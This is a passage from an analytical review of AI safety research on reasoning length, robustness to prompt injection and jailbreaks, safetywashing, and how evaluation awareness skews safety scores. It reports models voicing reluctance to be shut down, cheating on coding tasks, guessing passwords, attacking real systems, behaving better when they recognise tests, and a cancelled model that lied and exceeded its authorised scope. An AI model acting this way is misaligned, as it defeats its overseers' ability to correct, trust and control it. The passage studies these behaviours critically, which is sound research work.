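Suppose a model writes 800 tokens on average when asked for 1,000 and 3,800 when asked for 16,000, and its accuracy falls from 98 to 92 per cent. The larger request lowers accuracy by 6 points and adds 3,000 tokens to the output, so the formula gives a loss of 2 points per thousand tokens written. Dividing by the 15,000 extra tokens requested would give only 0.4.

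The formula is valid only if the request affects the score through length alone. If a request to use every token also pushes the model to use irrelevant numbers, and this lowers the score by 3 points at any length, then the tokens account for only the other 3 points and the true effect is 1 point per thousand tokens. Statisticians call this method instrumental variables and the condition the exclusion restriction. The data can provide evidence against the condition but cannot confirm it.

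There are good reasons for doubt in this study. The keywords became more insistent as the budget grew, and the runs without any reasoning used a different prompt that told the model not to think. Gema and colleagues also tried a milder prompt, which told the model it did not need to use the whole budget. On the puzzles, o3-mini became more accurate with larger budgets under the strict prompt and less accurate under the mild one. Unless the two prompts led to very different reasoning lengths, the wording itself must have affected accuracy.

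The same check strengthens the result for Claude Opus 4, whose accuracy on the counting task also fell with larger budgets under the mild prompt, at least when there were several distractors. The order to use every token therefore cannot fully explain the drop. The size of the effect per token remains uncertain, but the experiment directly measures the effect of requesting a larger budget, which is mainly what a developer needs to know when deciding whether to offer users one.

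### Answers about being shut down

The result most relevant to safety is about self-preservation. Gema and colleagues gave the models 953 multiple-choice questions about being switched off or replaced. In one, the developers have built a better assistant and decided to unplug the model, which must choose whether it is okay with that. As Claude Sonnet 4's reasoning grew longer, the share of answers in which it accepted being turned off fell from 60 to 47 per cent. The share rose slightly for OpenAI's o3, from 72 to 76 per cent, and stayed at 71 or 72 per cent for DeepSeek-R1.

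The drop is unlikely to be due to chance. If the questions are independent, the difference between two such percentages has a standard error of about 2.3 points, so 13 points is more than five standard errors. But the researchers chose to focus on this task because its trends were clear. They had tested nine models on 15 sets of safety questions, or 135 combinations, and most of the trends were flat or noisy. Claude Sonnet 4's result is therefore an exception and does not support a general claim that more reasoning increases self-preservation in models.

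The result also covers only what the model wrote, because the test gave it no opportunity to resist a shutdown. Without reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4 tended to dismiss the question by denying that it had any sense of self-preservation. With a reasoning budget of 16,384 tokens, it often described reluctance about no longer being able to help people, and questioned whether this preference was real or simulated. A prompt that asks how a model feels and tells it to keep thinking invites introspection, so the wording could account for some of the change. The researchers report this result only for requested budgets, so it can't be compared with results for natural-length reasoning.

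An average of 47 per cent could also come from two very different patterns. The model might consistently accept shutdown on about half the questions and reject it on the rest, or its answer to every question might vary between attempts. In a later study by some of the same researchers, Claude Sonnet 4 switched between the two answers on almost every attempt at a question about disconnection, although they picked that question as one of the most variable in the set.

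### Consistent and inconsistent errors

That study is *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026). It asks whether AI systems will fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by behaving erratically, as a "hot mess". The researchers put the same question to a model at least 30 times and divided its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error of the model's average answer, and variance measures how much individual answers scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is the variance divided by the total error, both summed over all questions. It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistakes and approaches 1 if its errors are nearly all inconsistent.

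Suppose a model answers a question with two options and picks the wrong one with probability *p*. In the squared-error version of the measure, the error is 2*p*, the squared bias is 2*p*² and the variance is 2*p*(1 − *p*), so error-incoherence is 1 − *p*. A model that is wrong 90 per cent of the time scores 0.1, and one that is wrong 1 per cent of the time scores 0.99. The main results use a version based on the logarithms of probabilities, which gave similar patterns.

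Hägele and colleagues related this measure to reasoning length in three ways.

| Comparison | What stays the same | Error-incoherence with longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Questions sorted by average length | The model | Higher |
| Answers to one question, split at the median length | The model and the question | Higher |
| The same questions with larger budgets | The model and the questions | Slightly lower, except in Claude Sonnet 4 |

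The main result comes from sorting questions by how many tokens or actions they took. Among graduate-level science questions, software tasks and safety questions, those that took the most also had the most inconsistent errors. But models reason for longer on harder questions, as the researchers point out, and difficulty can change error-incoherence on its own. If a model always gets the same 95 of 100 easy questions right and the same 5 wrong, perhaps because of a misconception, its error-incoherence is 0. If it guesses between two options on 100 hard questions, its error-incoherence is 0.5. Making the model reason for the same length on both sets would not necessarily change either figure.

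Splitting the answers to each question at the median length controls for the question's difficulty. The longer half still had much higher error-incoherence, both on the science questions and on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems where the researchers measured length in actions instead of tokens. Accuracy was similar in the two halves. Like the ranking of natural traces on the logic puzzles, this comparison doesn't control for the path each attempt takes. A programming agent whose first fix fails will take more actions and may end with almost any result, so an unlucky start could produce both the length and the inconsistency.

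Only the budget comparison is an intervention. On the science questions, larger budgets improved accuracy and slightly reduced error-incoherence in o3-mini and o4-mini. Hägele and colleagues describe this reduction as far smaller than the difference in incoherence between naturally short and long answers. They suggest that larger budgets give a model more chance to backtrack and correct itself. If longer reasoning made errors less consistent, larger budgets should have increased incoherence. The strong association at natural lengths is therefore better explained by difficult questions or attempts that went wrong. Long traces can still be a useful sign that an answer is unreliable.

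The researchers also reduced inconsistency by averaging answers, which does not require longer reasoning traces. They collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each science question and averaged them in groups. Averaging *E* answers divides the variance by *E* and does not change the bias. For example, if the squared bias is 0.32 and the variance is 0.48, error-incoherence is 0.6. With groups of eight, the variance falls to 0.06 and error-incoherence to about 0.16. Averaging works for exam questions, but not for an agent's irreversible actions, such as deleting a database.

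### The forecast of incoherent failures

Hägele and colleagues predict from these results that capable AI systems on hard tasks will sometimes cause something like industrial accidents but are less likely to consistently pursue a wrong goal. Anthropic put the finding more strongly in its Alignment Science Blog summary (February 2026), writing that failures are "increasingly dominated by incoherence rather than systematic misalignment" as tasks get harder and reasoning gets longer.

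Part of this forecast doesn't depend on length having a causal effect. If future systems take on harder tasks, and errors on harder tasks are less consistent, then a larger share of their errors may well be inconsistent. The weak point is inferring the amount of consistent error from its share. Suppose a model's error is 0.10 on short tasks, half of it bias, and 0.40 on long tasks, a quarter of it bias. Error-incoherence rises from 50 to 75 per cent, but bias doubles from 0.05 to 0.10. In the study's own results on the science questions, bias and variance both increased on the questions that took more reasoning, but variance increased faster, so consistent errors grew in absolute terms while becoming a smaller share of the total.

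The evidence on model size is mixed as well. In the Qwen3 family, larger models made fewer errors on a general-knowledge test. Their remaining errors became more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest, though the latter trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small transformers, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate an algorithm that finds the minimum of a function. The larger transformers reduced bias faster than variance. This comparison of sizes is properly controlled, but a toy optimiser is very different from an AI agent with goals.

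Critics objected soon after publication. RobertM, in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, gives the example of a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Nearly all its error is variance, but it could still coherently pursue goals contrary to human interests. RobertM adds that a rock would be extremely coherent by the same definition. Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's two lead authors, replied that the measure is undefined for a rock until someone specifies a training objective and a way to compare outcomes with it. This answers the rock example but not the first objection, that variance can make up most of a model's error even when the total error is very small.

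RobertM also complained that the paper basically assumes away deceptive schemers, models that hide their real aims. Sohl-Dickstein answered that such a model fits the framework well, because it would consistently achieve an outcome nobody wanted and its failures would count as bias. This is true by definition, but a schemer that behaved well whenever it recognised a test would show little bias in the test, so low measured bias on benchmarks is weak evidence that there are no schemers.

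The post *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the main experiment does not establish the paper's conclusion, because it bins questions by the number of reasoning tokens the models used. This criticism is fair for the sorted questions. The median split partly addresses it by removing differences in difficulty, but the budget comparison counts against the conclusion.

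Hägele and colleagues believe that the training objectives behind their tasks were not meaningfully misspecified, and they worry that with poorly specified objectives, systematic error would come to dominate as models improve. This may be the most important limit on the forecast. Anthropic's reward-seeking model, which attacked third-party systems to get an answer key after training on hackable tasks, is an example of this problem. Results on exam questions and unit tests are weak evidence of how common such failures will be. Hägele and colleagues call their measure "incoherence" in the ICLR 2026 version of the abstract and "error-incoherence" in the current paper. The newer name is better because the measure describes a share of errors on a test, not a general trait of the model.

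### Reasoning and resistance to attack

Longer reasoning might also help a model detect attempts to manipulate it. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI tested this on the company's o1-preview and o1-mini models in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025). They varied the requested amount of reasoning and the strength of the attacks, and did not train the models to resist any of them.

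Their clearest results come from tasks with an unambiguous rule. In one, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore all text between two tags. The attacker controlled that text and tried to make the model answer 42, add one to the right answer, or multiply it by seven. For a given strength of attack, the attacker's success rate generally fell towards zero as the model reasoned more. In some cases it rose first, apparently because a model with very little reasoning could not carry out the attacker's instructions either. More reasoning also protected a model reading web pages with planted commands.

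More reasoning gave mixed results on requests for harmful information. It helped against 35 known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to bypass a model's safety training, but made little difference against an automated attacker that could rewrite its request up to 25 times. At every level of reasoning, the attacker usually succeeded within a few attempts, often by removing the harmful intent and asking for general information on the same subject. Zaremba and colleagues argue that many of these answers did not break OpenAI's policies, though the automated grader counted them as failures. If so, the curve is flat partly because the grader measured failures poorly. It also reflects a real limit, since a model cannot reason its way to the correct decision when the policy doesn't clearly define what is allowed.

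The study also had 40 human attackers face five reasoning levels in random order, without knowing which level they faced. They found 20 successful prompts against each level, and the researchers then tried each prompt on the other four levels.

| | Level 1 (least reasoning) | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 (most reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per success | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
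| Success rate of prompts from other levels | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

Blinding and random order make this an unusually careful design, but with only 20 successes per level, each average number of attempts has a standard error of roughly a fifth of its value. The top level is about two standard errors better than the bottom one, and levels 2 to 4 are indistinguishable. The success rates of prompts from other levels may exaggerate the benefit of higher levels, because level 1 was tested on prompts that had beaten higher levels and level 5 on prompts that had beaten lower ones. If higher levels are harder to beat, the prompts used on level 1 were stronger.

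Requesting more reasoning made the models safer on average, but at every requested level except the lowest, attacks succeeded more often in the 5 per cent of cases with the most actual reasoning than in cases with a typical amount. Zaremba and colleagues call this "nerd sniping" and think the model gets trapped in unproductive loops. Another possible explanation is that a more effective attack causes both the long reasoning and the failure. An operator could sensibly request more reasoning and also flag any trace that is much longer than normal for its setting.

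Attackers can also try to shorten the reasoning. A "think less" prompt sharply reduced how much o1-mini reasoned and made attacks on it more successful, but worked less well on o1-preview. This fits the idea that reasoning protects the model but doesn't establish it, because the prompt could also have made the model more compliant in other ways.

### When the reasoning is visible

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) repeated the exercise on 12 open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* They used budget forcing to vary the reasoning length from 100 to 16,000 tokens, and at first judged only the final answers. The results agreed with OpenAI's. QwQ-32B ignored about 35 per cent of planted instructions with 100 tokens of reasoning and about 75 per cent with 16,000. Its success rate at protecting a secret in its prompt rose from about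 60 to 80 per cent. Refusal rates for harmful requests barely changed, and Qwen3-8B's stayed near 70 per cent.

The prompts in the planted-instruction test told the models not to follow other instructions in the data. Wu and colleagues attribute the gain mainly to the models having time to recognise and apply this rule. A 100-token limit probably interrupts many models before they can do this. As with accuracy, much of the gain may therefore come from letting them finish reasoning.

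The researchers then scored the reasoning text itself and found the opposite trend. The reasoning of R1-Qwen-14B, a model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, was at first free of the planted material in about 90 per cent of cases, but this share fell to under 20 per cent as the limit rose. On harmful requests, the models' scores fell by 20 to 40 per cent.

Much of this decline follows from the way the score works. A trace fails if forbidden material appears anywhere in it, so extending a trace can turn a pass into a failure but never the reverse. If each token has a probability *q* of being forbidden, the chance of at least one in *L* tokens is

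1 − (1 − *q*)^*L*

If the chance of a failure at each token, *q*, is one in 10,000, a trace of 100 tokens has a 1 per cent chance of failing and a trace of 16,000 has an 80 per cent chance, even though *q* stays the same throughout. A trace could also fail because it quotes a planted instruction in order to reject it.

Whether such a failure matters depends on who can see the reasoning and what the attacker wants. Wu and colleagues accept that planted instructions in the reasoning are less of a concern, because an attacker who plants them usually wants to change the final output. A password in visible reasoning is a leak whatever the final answer contains. Hiding the reasoning helps, but in a public competition, attackers extracted hidden reasoning from both o1-preview and o1-mini at least ten times in fewer than 8,000 attempts.

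Reasoning can also cause harm directly if the model can use tools while it reasons. To simulate this, the researchers told open models that they could call outside programs during their reasoning. Phi-4-reasoning avoided unsafe calls in every case with 100 reasoning tokens, but in only about 87 per cent of cases with 8,000. The models had no real tools and weren't trained to use them this way, so the experiment demonstrates the risk but is a poor guide to its size in commercial agents.

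The benefit of reasoning may depend on how robust the model already is. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that extra reasoning and similar methods added more robustness to models that were already robust, for example after training on attacks, and that model size did not explain the difference. It proposes that reasoning helps a model apply its safety instructions to an attack only when the parts of that attack resemble its training data. If this is right, the slope of a robustness curve is specific to the model and the kind of attack, and researchers would need to test a newer model before assuming that the gains measured on o1 in 2025 apply to it.

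## Safety scores across models and releases

Experiments on reasoning length test one model at a time. Laboratories more often use safety scores to compare models, such as when they announce that a new release misbehaves less than its predecessor. These comparisons have the same confounders as comparisons of capability scores. In addition, some safety tests largely measure capability, and newer models may be better at recognising when someone is testing them.

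### Safety benchmarks that track capability

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) checked how closely scores on common safety benchmarks follow general capability. The title refers to presenting an advance in capability as progress on safety.

The researchers first gave each of 26 chat models a capability score. They converted the models' results on 12 benchmarks, including MMLU and GSM8K, to a common scale and calculated the first principal component, the technique Ruan and colleagues used for observational scaling laws. This component captured 71 per cent of the variation between models. Llama 3 70B scored 4.58, and a Qwen 1.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters scored −7.56.

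They then calculated the Spearman correlation between the capability score and each safety benchmark, where a higher benchmark score always means safer behaviour. This correlation compares rankings, so it is 1 if both measures put the models in the same order and −1 if the orders are opposite. They repeated the calculation with training compute for the 21 models whose compute they could estimate.

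| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability | Correlation with compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages (used in research on supervising AI) | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 0.33 | 0.34 |
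| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding US stereotypes | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting them | −0.31 | −0.15 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 | −0.91 |

Ren and colleagues compare these figures with the average correlation between two capability benchmarks, 0.68. That baseline is a little too low, because a benchmark usually correlates more strongly with a component built from many tests than with any single test. If the component captures 71 per cent of the variation, a typical capability benchmark correlates with it at about √0.71, or 0.84. ETHICS and TruthfulQA come close to this. Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by which of two answers users prefer, has a correlation of 0.62 and looks less like a pure capability test than the paper suggests.

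The low correlations are imprecise. With 26 models, Discrim-Eval's correlation of 0.33 is compatible with anything from about −0.1 to 0.6, and the true uncertainty is larger because several models come from the same developer. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and Ren and colleagues advise rechecking the correlations as training methods change.

### Three explanations for the same correlation

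Ren and colleagues treat a high correlation with capability as a sign that a benchmark probably measures capability. But TruthfulQA's correlation of 0.81 could arise in at least three ways. Greater capability might make models more truthful, because they know more and reason better. TruthfulQA and the capability tests might instead measure the same skill at answering multiple-choice questions, with no change in what models tell their users. Or developers might give larger models more safety training, which would be a confounder.

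Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by training models of several sizes with the same recipe, giving them all the same safety training, and measuring their behaviour in ordinary use as well as on the benchmark.

| Source of the correlation | Benchmark score with more compute | Behaviour in use with more compute |
|---|---|---|
| Capability improves safety | Rises | Improves |
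| Both tests measure one skill | Rises | Stays the same |
| Larger models get more safety training | Stays the same | Stays the same |

If safety training is the cause, the score should rise when researchers increase that training at a fixed model size. All three causes could also contribute at once. Researchers also have to decide what counts as "the same safety training" across model sizes, since a fixed number of examples is a smaller share of a larger model's training.

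Among 27 base models with no safety tuning, TruthfulQA scores still correlated with capability at 0.70. Differences in tuning are therefore unlikely to explain most of the correlation, although the models' pretraining data may also have differed. Sycophancy was about as strongly related to capability in base models as in chat models.

In other cases, the safety test and the capability test seem to share a skill. AdvGLUE takes questions from GLUE, a test of language understanding, and adds typos and other changes meant to trick a model. Its correlation with capability was 0.66, compared with 0.62 for the corresponding GLUE questions, so the changes did not reduce the correlation.

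For the Brier score, the overlap follows from algebra. Researchers use this score to measure calibration, meaning how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. It splits into two terms:

Brier score = E[(accuracy − confidence)²] + E[accuracy × (1 − accuracy)]

Here accuracy is the share of answers that are right at a given level of confidence. Suppose one model is 60 per cent confident in every answer and gets 60 per cent right, while another is 95 per cent confident and gets 95 per cent right. Both are perfectly calibrated, so the first term is zero for each. But their Brier scores, where lower is better, are 0.24 and about 0.05, because the second term is smaller for the more accurate model. Across chat models, performance on the Brier score correlated with accuracy at 0.96, compared with 0.20 for a measure based on the first term alone.

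A safety gain that correlates with capability can still be real. A model that gives fewer false answers because it knows more is safer for someone asking about a drug dose. Ren and colleagues accept this for benchmarks that measure a real safety property. They expect such properties to improve as models scale, and recommend that safety researchers work on problems that scaling will not solve. Their forecast is sound if capability causes the gain, but a gain caused by extra safety training will last only as long as developers keep providing that training.

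The accusation of safetywashing is therefore mainly that laboratories credit their safety research for improvements that a larger training run would have brought anyway. An improvement on one benchmark also does not mean that overall risk has fallen, since models that did better on TruthfulQA also tended to answer more questions about biological weapons correctly.

### How recognising a test changes the score

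Behaviour in use is the hardest part of the proposed experiment to measure, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. Let *a* be the share of test runs in which the model recognises the test, *m*₁ its rate of misbehaviour in those runs and *m*₀ its rate in the others. Then

measured misbehaviour = *a* × *m*₁ + (1 − *a*) × *m*₀

Suppose a model misbehaves 5 per cent of the time when it identifies a prompt as a test and 20 per cent of the time otherwise. If it identifies 30 per cent of tests, the measured rate is 15.5 per cent. If its successor has the same two rates but identifies 60 per cent of tests, the measured rate falls to 11 per cent. The laboratory would report a reduction of nearly a third, but users whose prompts the model does not mistake for tests would still face a rate of 20 per cent.

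*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a frontier model's alignment because the model's outputs so often stated that it was in a test.

Believing that it is being tested, rightly or wrongly, can also make a model behave worse. In an assessment of cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic described a Claude model that attacked systems on the real internet while repeatedly writing that it believed it was in a simulation. Here *m*₁ might be higher than *m*₀, and the test would make the model look worse than it is. Anthropic checked whether the belief explained the attacks by editing the transcript to make it clearer that the situation was real. Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater possibility of harm but still took offensive actions, so the belief was at most part of the reason, though this evidence comes from a single edited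 transcript.

### Awareness, model size and training

The improvement in the example is inflated only if awareness increases from one model to the next. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) presents evidence that awareness grows with model size, based on 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters from the Gemma, Phi-3, GPT-OSS and Llama 3.1 families. The researchers excluded Qwen models because their awareness followed an unusual pattern, which they linked to earlier reports of benchmark contamination.

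A later study, *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026), tested the claim that awareness follows a power law and found no uniform trend across 11 models in three families. The researchers trained probes, simple classifiers that predict from a model's internal activations whether a prompt is a test. In Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2, the best probe's performance either fluctuated as model size increased or was worse for larger models. What the probes could detect also did not reliably match how the models behaved.

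The two studies used different models, so both could be right about their own samples. But removing a model family because it does not fit the pattern makes any law fitted to the rest look more general than it is. A probe's accuracy is also an imperfect measure of awareness, because a probe can detect information about the test in an activation even if the model does not use it.

Models of different sizes may also use different clues to recognise a test. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (Singh and Chaudhary, 2026) studied models from the Gemma 3, Phi-3 and Llama 3 families with between 1 billion and about 14 billion parameters. The smaller models recognised tests by the format of the prompt, while the larger ones often reasoned about the situation. If models differ in this way, rewriting multiple-choice questions as ordinary requests would hide the test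 from a small model but perhaps not from a large one, and the slope of awareness against size would depend on the format of the prompts.

Training can change awareness at a fixed size. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), researchers fine-tuned models to be more sycophantic, and the models became better at detecting signs of a test. The researchers also strengthened sycophancy directly inside OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20b, using activation steering. This technique adds a chosen direction *v* to the model's internal state *h* as it runs:

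new *h* = *h* + λ*v*

The number λ sets the strength of the push. Awareness rose about as much as it did from strengthening features related to scheming. A developer who trains a model to please users might therefore raise its awareness unintentionally.

More training does not always have this effect. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, tracks a related behaviour during reinforcement learning. It measures how often the model mentions a grader when its prompt does not. In long coding tasks, the model did so in most episodes from the start. The overall rate could have risen because episodes became longer, so Anthropic examined short and long episodes separately and found that the rate stayed roughly constant in each group. In alignment training tasks, the rate was only about 5 per cent at the end. These results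 rule out a large rise in what the model wrote about graders during reinforcement learning, but not a rise in unstated awareness of them.

### Experiments that change awareness

Researchers can measure the effect of awareness by changing it while keeping the model and the test the same. The most direct way is to tell the model what situation it is in. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a coding environment designed to tempt models into cheating and added one line to the prompt, telling the model that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour.

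| Share of runs with cheating | Original prompt | Prompt with the extra line | Effect of the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% | −4 points |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% | −27 points |
| Difference between releases | −23 points | −46 points | |

The line barely affected the older model but removed most of the newer model's cheating. This doubled the apparent improvement between the two releases, from 23 points to 46. Even if both models recognised the same share of tests, the newer one's score would benefit more, because recognition changes its behaviour more. In the formula, *m*₁ fell by much more than *m*₀.

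peralice calls the result very tentative. It concerns one environment and one added line, which peralice picked because it had been the most telling change in earlier work. Fable 5.2 may also have recognised some of the tests with the original prompt, so 34 per cent is not necessarily its rate in ordinary work. There is some evidence that the rate depends on how obvious the temptation is. Across peralice's benchmark, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10 per cent of runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in about 30 per cent. But when peralice gave Fable 5.2 a task from the ordinary coding benchmark TerminalBench 4.0 that happened to have exploitable flaws, it cheated there too.

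Wording matters in these experiments. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used a model trained to produce a marker in tests, so researchers could check whether an intervention had worked. Adding a sentence that said the scenario was not an evaluation almost eliminated the marker on every dataset. A sentence about deployment had a much weaker effect, perhaps because a developer can also test a model after deployment. Activation steering had less effect than the sentences. An experiment that used only the deployment wording, or only steering, could show no change in behaviour simply because the model still treated the scenario as a test.

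Anthropic steered Claude Opus 4.6 by inhibiting the internal representations associated with recognising a test. The model's system card, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's review *Claude Opus 4.6*, reports modest increases in some forms of misbehaviour, especially helping with misuse and obeying harmful system prompts, and limited effects elsewhere. One explanation is that the model behaves worse when it does not suspect a test. Anthropic also suggests that wondering whether a request is a test may be part of how the model spots misuse. If so, the model would also wonder this with real users, and the unsteered score would be the better guide to its behaviour in use.

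Mowshowitz thinks this should not be hard to check, which seems right. Anthropic could apply the same steering to replays of real misuse attempts. If the model became more cooperative with those too, steering would be damaging its judgement about misuse in general. The review also notes that steering reduced the model's statements about being in a test more than its unspoken awareness, so the modest increases may understate the full effect.

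Steering can have effects that do not work through awareness. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports how often Llama 3.3 Nemotron 49B favoured its own preservation when steered towards less or more awareness. Suppressing awareness left this rate nearly unchanged, while raising awareness cut it from 56.7 to 39.9 per cent.

Both results are less informative than they look. Without steering, only 0.8 per cent of the model's responses contained words associated with awareness, so suppressing awareness could remove very little. When the researchers raised awareness, that share rose by 4.4 points to 5.2 per cent, but the self-preservation rate fell by 16.8 points. Even if every additional response containing these words had changed from self-preserving to not, this would explain only about a quarter of the fall. Either the model often became aware without saying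 so, or the steering changed its answers in some other way. Requested reasoning budgets have the same problem.

This experiment would have been most useful for Claude Haiku 4.5, which had the highest awareness in the sample, at 42.6 per cent, and a self-preservation rate of only 12.7 per cent. The researchers say they cannot tell whether the model has little self-preservation bias or hides it in tests, because they had no steering results for it. Anthropic does not publish the model's weights, so outsiders cannot steer it.

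There may also be more than one kind of evaluation awareness. In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, Zhuang and Aranguri (2026) separated thoughts in Qwen3-32B's reasoning that the user was testing its ability to follow instructions from thoughts that the user was testing its boundaries. The model complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often after thoughts about ability. To test whether the thoughts influenced compliance, they inserted such thoughts at the start of the reasoning in responses that had shown no awareness. Ten of the 11 insertions moved compliance in the predicted direction.

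An average over both kinds of thought can therefore hide opposite effects. Removing half of a model's awareness could make it comply more or less, depending on which half is removed. The experiment by Singh and Chaudhary has a similar limitation. They combined steering with rewritten prompts and changed the model's behaviour in 70.58 per cent of cases. But they chose 200 prompts with very high awareness, and rewriting a prompt can change the response for reasons unrelated to awareness. Their result shows that the combined method is powerful, but it doesn't measure how much awareness distorts an ordinary safety score.

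### Claims about new releases

*Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (Anthropic, September 2026) reports that the model had the best scores of any model so far on Anthropic's automated behavioural audit, which puts models through thousands of simulated scenarios. It also reports that the model was much less likely than recent models to take hard-to-reverse actions or exceed the limits it had been given.

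Increased awareness of being tested may explain part of the gain. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, compares Anthropic's figures for the share of transcripts in which the model treated the situation as a test and this shaped a concrete choice. Anthropic obtained these figures by examining models' internal activations during the audit.

| Model | Audit transcripts in which awareness shaped a choice |
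|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

As a rough upper bound, suppose awareness prevented all misbehaviour in those transcripts, and the rate in the remaining ones did not change between releases. Measured misbehaviour would then fall by about 6 per cent from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 (a ratio of 0.64/0.68) and by about 12 per cent from Mythos 5.1 to Mythos 5.2. A 6 per cent reduction would hardly justify the words "much less likely", so increased awareness alone probably does not explain the improvement in Opus 5.5.

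The calculation could understate the effect if models mainly recognise the scenarios that would tempt them most, because recognising those tests would prevent more misbehaviour than average. It also relies on Anthropic's method detecting awareness that models do not express. cheema mainly complains that the system card for Mythos 5.2 reports how common awareness is but gives almost no estimate of how much it changes behaviour, or in which direction. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

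Other things changed along with awareness. Anthropic broadened its alignment testing for Opus 5.5 to include longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios based on real incidents. This improves the tests, but a comparison with older models is fair only if they are tested on the new scenarios too. Opus 5.5 was also more capable than Opus 5, and its training may have differed in ways that outsiders cannot see. Anthropic's cards give little detail about training beyond broad types of data, and Mowshowitz (2026) found no meaningful difference between the latest training description and earlier ones in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

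Changes to training tasks could explain some of Opus 5.5's better behaviour, independently of size or compute. While training Mythos 5.1, Anthropic discovered that some computer-use tasks rewarded models for guessing passwords. It audited all its computer-use tasks and found that around half encouraged cheating or made it easy. It temporarily removed these from future training runs and added tasks that discourage cheating. This explanation applies only if Opus 5.5 was among those later runs.

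The same episode shows how much a safety record depends on the tests available. On a large set of coding tasks, Mythos 5.1 successfully cheated in about 0.06 per cent of training episodes, while earlier Claude models did so in 0.12 to 0.44 per cent. But in a new test, where models faced a login screen without a password, all the production Claude models that Anthropic tried guessed passwords or sought credentials in every run. Anthropic had checked its training tasks using older models, which were not capable enough to find some of the ways to cheat.

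The grader has to stay the same as well. Anthropic uses Claude models to judge many transcripts, and Mythos 5.1 was slightly more lenient when told that Claude had written the text. If a laboratory updates its grader and its model together, the score could improve even if behaviour stays the same. Anthropic avoided this problem in one comparison, where Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 did the same tasks from 16 coding environments and the same judge assessed both. The two models mentioned graders at similar rates.

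An automated auditor's instructions can also affect safety scores. The UK AI Security Institute's *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) used a model as the auditor and included two versions of its research scenarios. In one, the prompt gave the auditor the ultimate goal of finding misalignment by getting the other model to secretly sabotage its task. The other version omitted this goal and described the exercise as a benign evaluation. A model tested under the second prompt has less reason to misbehave, and perhaps less reason to suspect a test.

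Even with the same tests, whether a model is "safer than its predecessor" depends on which score is used. Opus 5.5 did best on the audit, but Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reports that, without the safeguards used in production, it refused malicious requests in coding and computer-use tests at the lowest rate of the models evaluated. It also helped with legitimate security work at the highest rate, so it probably refused less because it was more willing to do security work of any kind.

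Earlier releases also had mixed results. Claude Sonnet 5 scored better than Sonnet 4.6 on most alignment measures, but Anthropic also found that its outputs significantly more often described its situation as a test, which makes the improvement harder to interpret. Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse on overall misaligned behaviour than Opus 5, released five weeks earlier, but better than Mythos 5. Anthropic nonetheless raised its estimate of catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low" at that time because of incidents during cybersecurity evaluations.

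### GPT-6.1 Astra and unreleased models

OpenAI had a clearer reversal that same month. It had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, soon after GPT-6 Astra, but cancelled the release because of safety concerns. The company had expected the new model to be a major improvement, especially at working without human help, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), which summarises a Wall Street Journal report. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that OpenAI's head of safety, Saachi Jain, said the model had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations. The evaluations tested whether the model stayed within its authorised scope and whether it accurately reported what it had done.

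This case contradicts the idea that each increase in capability improves behaviour, but one case cannot establish that more capable models are generally less safe. The cause is unknown. Greater capability may have contributed, because a model that works independently for longer has more opportunities to exceed its authority. A change in the training tasks could have had the same effect. In principle, a model can also look worse than its predecessor because it recognises less often that it is being tested.

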